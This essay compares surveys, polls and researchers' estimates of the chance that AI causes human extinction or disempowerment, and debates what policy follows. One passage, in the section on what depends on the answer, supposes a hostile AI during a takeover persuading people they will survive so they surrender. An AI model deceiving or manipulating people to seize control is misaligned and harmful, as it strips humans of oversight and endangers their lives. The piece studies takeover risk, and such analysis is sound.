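Surveys can't settle the matter, because most cover the whole chain of stages and many combine extinction with disempowerment. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is the best known. Kauk (2026) asked AI models the same question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a standing panel of experts. The table compares these with a survey of people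 at a summit on existential risk and a small poll on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.

| Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | The same | 10% |
| The audience at Harvard, before the event | Nearly the same | 40–60% |
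| 59 people at the summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 12 forum users, 2025 | Mass loss of life, if somebody builds AGI | 15% |
| The expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

None of these questions is about what would happen to people after a takeover. Someone sure that AI would disempower everyone but kill nobody could answer the first four the same way as someone sure that it would kill everyone.

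The researchers in the 2023 survey had published in leading AI venues, so they know the technology well, but their answers varied widely. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's framing and reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms like discrimination and loss of privacy.

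The summit's attendees lead work on existential risk, and most presumably chose that work because they thought the danger was high. Half of the published answers were between 14% and 50%, but the full range was 5% to 95%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the organisers' outlook, and had given them influential memos to read. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' views varied widely.

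Respondents at the summit also interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One counted it only if humanity's values were also lost. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. A person commenting on the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly accepted Greenblatt's estimate of how likely a takeover would be to cause extinction. That implies roughly a 9% chance of extinction, but the same person would presumably have answered 35% or more to the survey's question.

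The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI. They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Their answers are therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks, or even what other Harvard students think.

The forum polls were tiny, but they are unusual in having separate questions about deaths and disempowerment. Of the 21 people who defined "doom", about 80% did not include disempowerment. The median probability was 15% for mass deaths and also 15% for disempowerment without mass deaths. The person who ran the polls gave 15% to the first and 60% to the second, so that person's probability of "doom" is 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts.

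The expert panel's question is clearer because it specifies a number of deaths. The rapid scenario is the relevant one for superintelligence because in it AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median is 10% in that scenario and 2% if progress is slow. Since extinction would also kill more than 10% of people, the median expert's chance of extinction this century can't be higher than these figures. But the experts may give low figures because they don't expect a takeover, not because they think AIs would spare people after one.

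An earlier report from the same panel gave 23% for rapid progress. This was the experts' estimate of the share of panel members who would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, not the probability of that scenario, so it can't be used to weight an average of the two scenarios. This came out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, and the Institute changed the report's wording after readers complained.

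Two other surveys of researchers did not ask for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. People can worry most about something likely and still think something worse has a 5% chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a different survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

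Most researchers may not have considered the arguments about what an AI would do once in power. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. That doesn't prove them wrong, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

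The AI models' estimates vary much less than people's, with 90% of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks this apparent consensus plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written, shaped by how developers trained the models. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. More expensive models gave higher estimates, around 13% for the most expensive and 7% for the cheapest. This might be because greater capability leads to higher estimates, or only because the models were trained on different texts.

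### Figures from individuals

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers from leading laboratories gave estimates, most of which concern extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

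These figures don't show how likely people think it is that a takeover would kill everyone. Someone who gives 10% for extinction and 12% for a takeover expects a takeover to kill everyone in about five cases out of six. If they give 80% for a takeover instead, they expect extinction in only one case out of eight. On whether a takeover would lead to extinction, the first person is close to Yudkowsky and the second is more optimistic than Greenblatt.

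Press reports make the confusion worse. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but the article quotes Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano is among those who have argued hardest that the two are different. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff, but it too defines catastrophe as losing control. That would mean a 19% chance of extinction with Greenblatt's conditional figure, or 74% with a conditional figure of 99%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

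The exact values of the highest estimates may not mean much. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, gives 99% according to Field and 99.99% according to Axios. The odds differ by a factor of about 100, but anyone quoting either figure would be making the same point. Axios also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10–20% and says that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

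More discussion might still narrow the gap. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and seldom about values. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can in principle help settle such questions, though most of the evidence about life after a takeover would arrive too late to use.

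### What depends on the answer

Greenblatt thinks very little follows from these probabilities. On most views of the world, he says, a person's actions probably shouldn't change much whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%. Humans would lose control of their future either way, and the future would probably be much worse as a result. Levin agrees that few decisions depend on these numbers.

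With a 20% chance of a takeover and eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 800 million if a takeover kills half of humanity on average, and about 1.6 billion if it kills 99%. Almost any measure worth taking to prevent 1.6 billion deaths would also be worth taking to prevent 800 million.

But whether a takeover kills people matters more to those who don't mind disempowerment much. About 80% of those who defined "doom" in the forum poll didn't count disempowerment as doom. The person who ran the poll thought that an AI in control might quickly end poverty and ageing. For someone with that view, how bad a takeover would be depends almost entirely on whether it kills people.

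The share of people a takeover would kill can also matter when a decision is finely balanced. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by ten years would halve a 20% chance of takeover. The delay would save 400 million lives on average if a takeover kills half of humanity, and about 790 million if it kills 99%. But about 60 million people die every year, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent nearly all of those deaths, in which case ten years of delay could lose as many as 600 million lives. Someone who cared only about people now living would then oppose the delay on Greenblatt's figures and support it on Yudkowsky's. These numbers are invented, and the assumption about medicine is extreme. Anyone who also cared about future generations, or about humans staying in control, could easily favour the delay on both sets of figures.

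The estimate might matter most during a takeover. People have no reason to surrender to a hostile AI if they believe it will kill them anyway, but they may surrender if they expect it to spare them. The AI would therefore gain by convincing them that they would survive, whether or not that was true. Fighting might stop the AI, or it might give the AI a reason to kill far more people.

### Exaggerating the danger and playing it down

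Shulman is concerned about honesty. Yudkowsky has told podcast audiences that people will almost certainly die, and Shulman thinks many people understand Soares to be saying the same. But Soares cares much more about losing the rest of the universe. Shulman argues that it is deceptive to say that everyone will almost certainly be killed without believing it, because the claim frightens people into sharing a priority they wouldn't otherwise have. He compares this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill every human.

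Soares rejects the charge because he stated the limits of his post and believes the full conclusion. The criticism therefore applies to people who repeat "everyone will die" because it is effective, without checking whether they believe the last step. It is weaker against someone who has considered that step and believes it, though such a person can still be overconfident.

RomanS worries more about despair, since people who are certain of death won't prepare to survive. If Christiano is right that even a very weak preference in an AI could save everyone, developers might try to give AIs at least that much concern for existing people, in case full alignment fails. Someone 99.9999% sure of extinction would see no point in trying. Soares would answer that instilling even this much concern is almost as hard as full alignment, so the effort is better spent elsewhere. If he is wrong, near-certainty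 could lead people to neglect a precaution that would have worked.

Underestimating the chance of extinction is also dangerous. A 25% chance of extinction after a takeover sounds reassuring only when compared with 99%, and Greenblatt's estimate still implies about four billion deaths on average. "Some people would survive" could also mean that only a few thousand people live on as captives. Another commenter, who thought extinction after a takeover fairly unlikely, still called it "totally insane" to depend on an AI's mercy or to think that the possibility of mercy made the situation acceptable.

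The case for stopping AI development doesn't require near-certainty either. MIRI wants governments to halt it, and Kraus describes a treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares under which countries would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus finds their confidence unjustified but still says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. In the forum poll, the median respondent thought that a 1% chance of doom was enough to make building AGI unacceptable, though at most seven people answered. If the chance of takeover is 20%, the chance of extinction is above 1% whether we use Greenblatt's figure for the chance that a takeover leads to extinction or a figure of 99%. The two results would fall on opposite sides of 1% only if a takeover were quite unlikely. With a 2% chance of takeover, for example,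 the chance of extinction would be 0.5% using Greenblatt's figure and almost 2% using the other.

People who don't claim that death is nearly certain have asked for weaker measures. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Clark reprinted, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies say that society "may need the option to buy time" and ask only for the tools to do so.

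How likely people think disaster is affects how much they would expect to lose from a halt. A ban lasting decades would mean going without whatever a safe superintelligence could have done, including curing diseases that will kill people now alive. People who think that building one means almost certain death would expect to lose very little from a ban, while those who see a good chance that it would be aligned would expect to lose a great deal and might prefer a pause with conditions for ending it. This difference depends mainly on how likely they think alignment is to fail, and much less on whether they think an unaligned AI would leave survivors.
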